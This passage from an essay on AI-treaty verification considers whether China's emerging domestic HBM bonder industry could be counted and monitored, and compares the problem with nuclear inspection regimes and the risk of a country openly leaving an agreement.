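This argument is convincing on whether an industry exists. A careful monitor in late 2026 would already know that China has companies trying to make HBM bonders. But a treaty would depend on knowing how many machines exist and where they are, and a company can operate openly while keeping both private, as Naura has. Scher and Thiergart's judgement also concerns an entire secret supply chain, whereas a state could build bonders openly and hide only where some of them went.

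The nuclear record is mixed. According to Baker, the strongest widely used system of nuclear inspection has had no known major failures, but an earlier system repeatedly missed secret sites, as in Iraq. Public information about bonders today resembles the earlier system, since it covers what companies choose or have to declare. Inspectors under the stronger system also receive tips from national intelligence agencies. Such tips would be harder to interpret in an open industry, where workers and machines would have ordinary reasons to be almost anywhere.

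### Whether the warning is already spent

The opposite objection is that it is too late to act on the warning. By the end of 2024 it was clear that China was funding domestic chipmaking equipment and that American controls had given its memory makers a strong reason to buy it. By August 2026 Naura had reported orders for hybrid bonders. On this view, governments that wanted to use foreign bonder sales to measure China's HBM capacity should have agreed on rules years ago.

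Part of that opportunity has gone, because a monitor can no longer assume that foreign suppliers sell every bonder in China. But there is still no public evidence that a Chinese memory maker has accepted a domestic thermocompression bonder. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT expects to expand HBM production in 2027. The thermocompression bonders for that expansion may still be on order or not yet built, so a count that began now could include them.

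The value of the remaining warning also depends on which danger is greater. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay on slowing AI development by agreement, considers the open breakdown of a deal a bigger and more neglected risk than a secret project. If so, evidence of a working domestic industry matters even if it doesn't show whether the state is cheating, because it helps other governments estimate how quickly the state could expand after leaving the deal. Foreign governments could cut off a country that relied on Hanmi's bonders as soon as it withdrew, although machines already in place would keep running. A country with its own established toolmakers could order more machines the same day and, at the delivery times assumed above, have them running about four months later.
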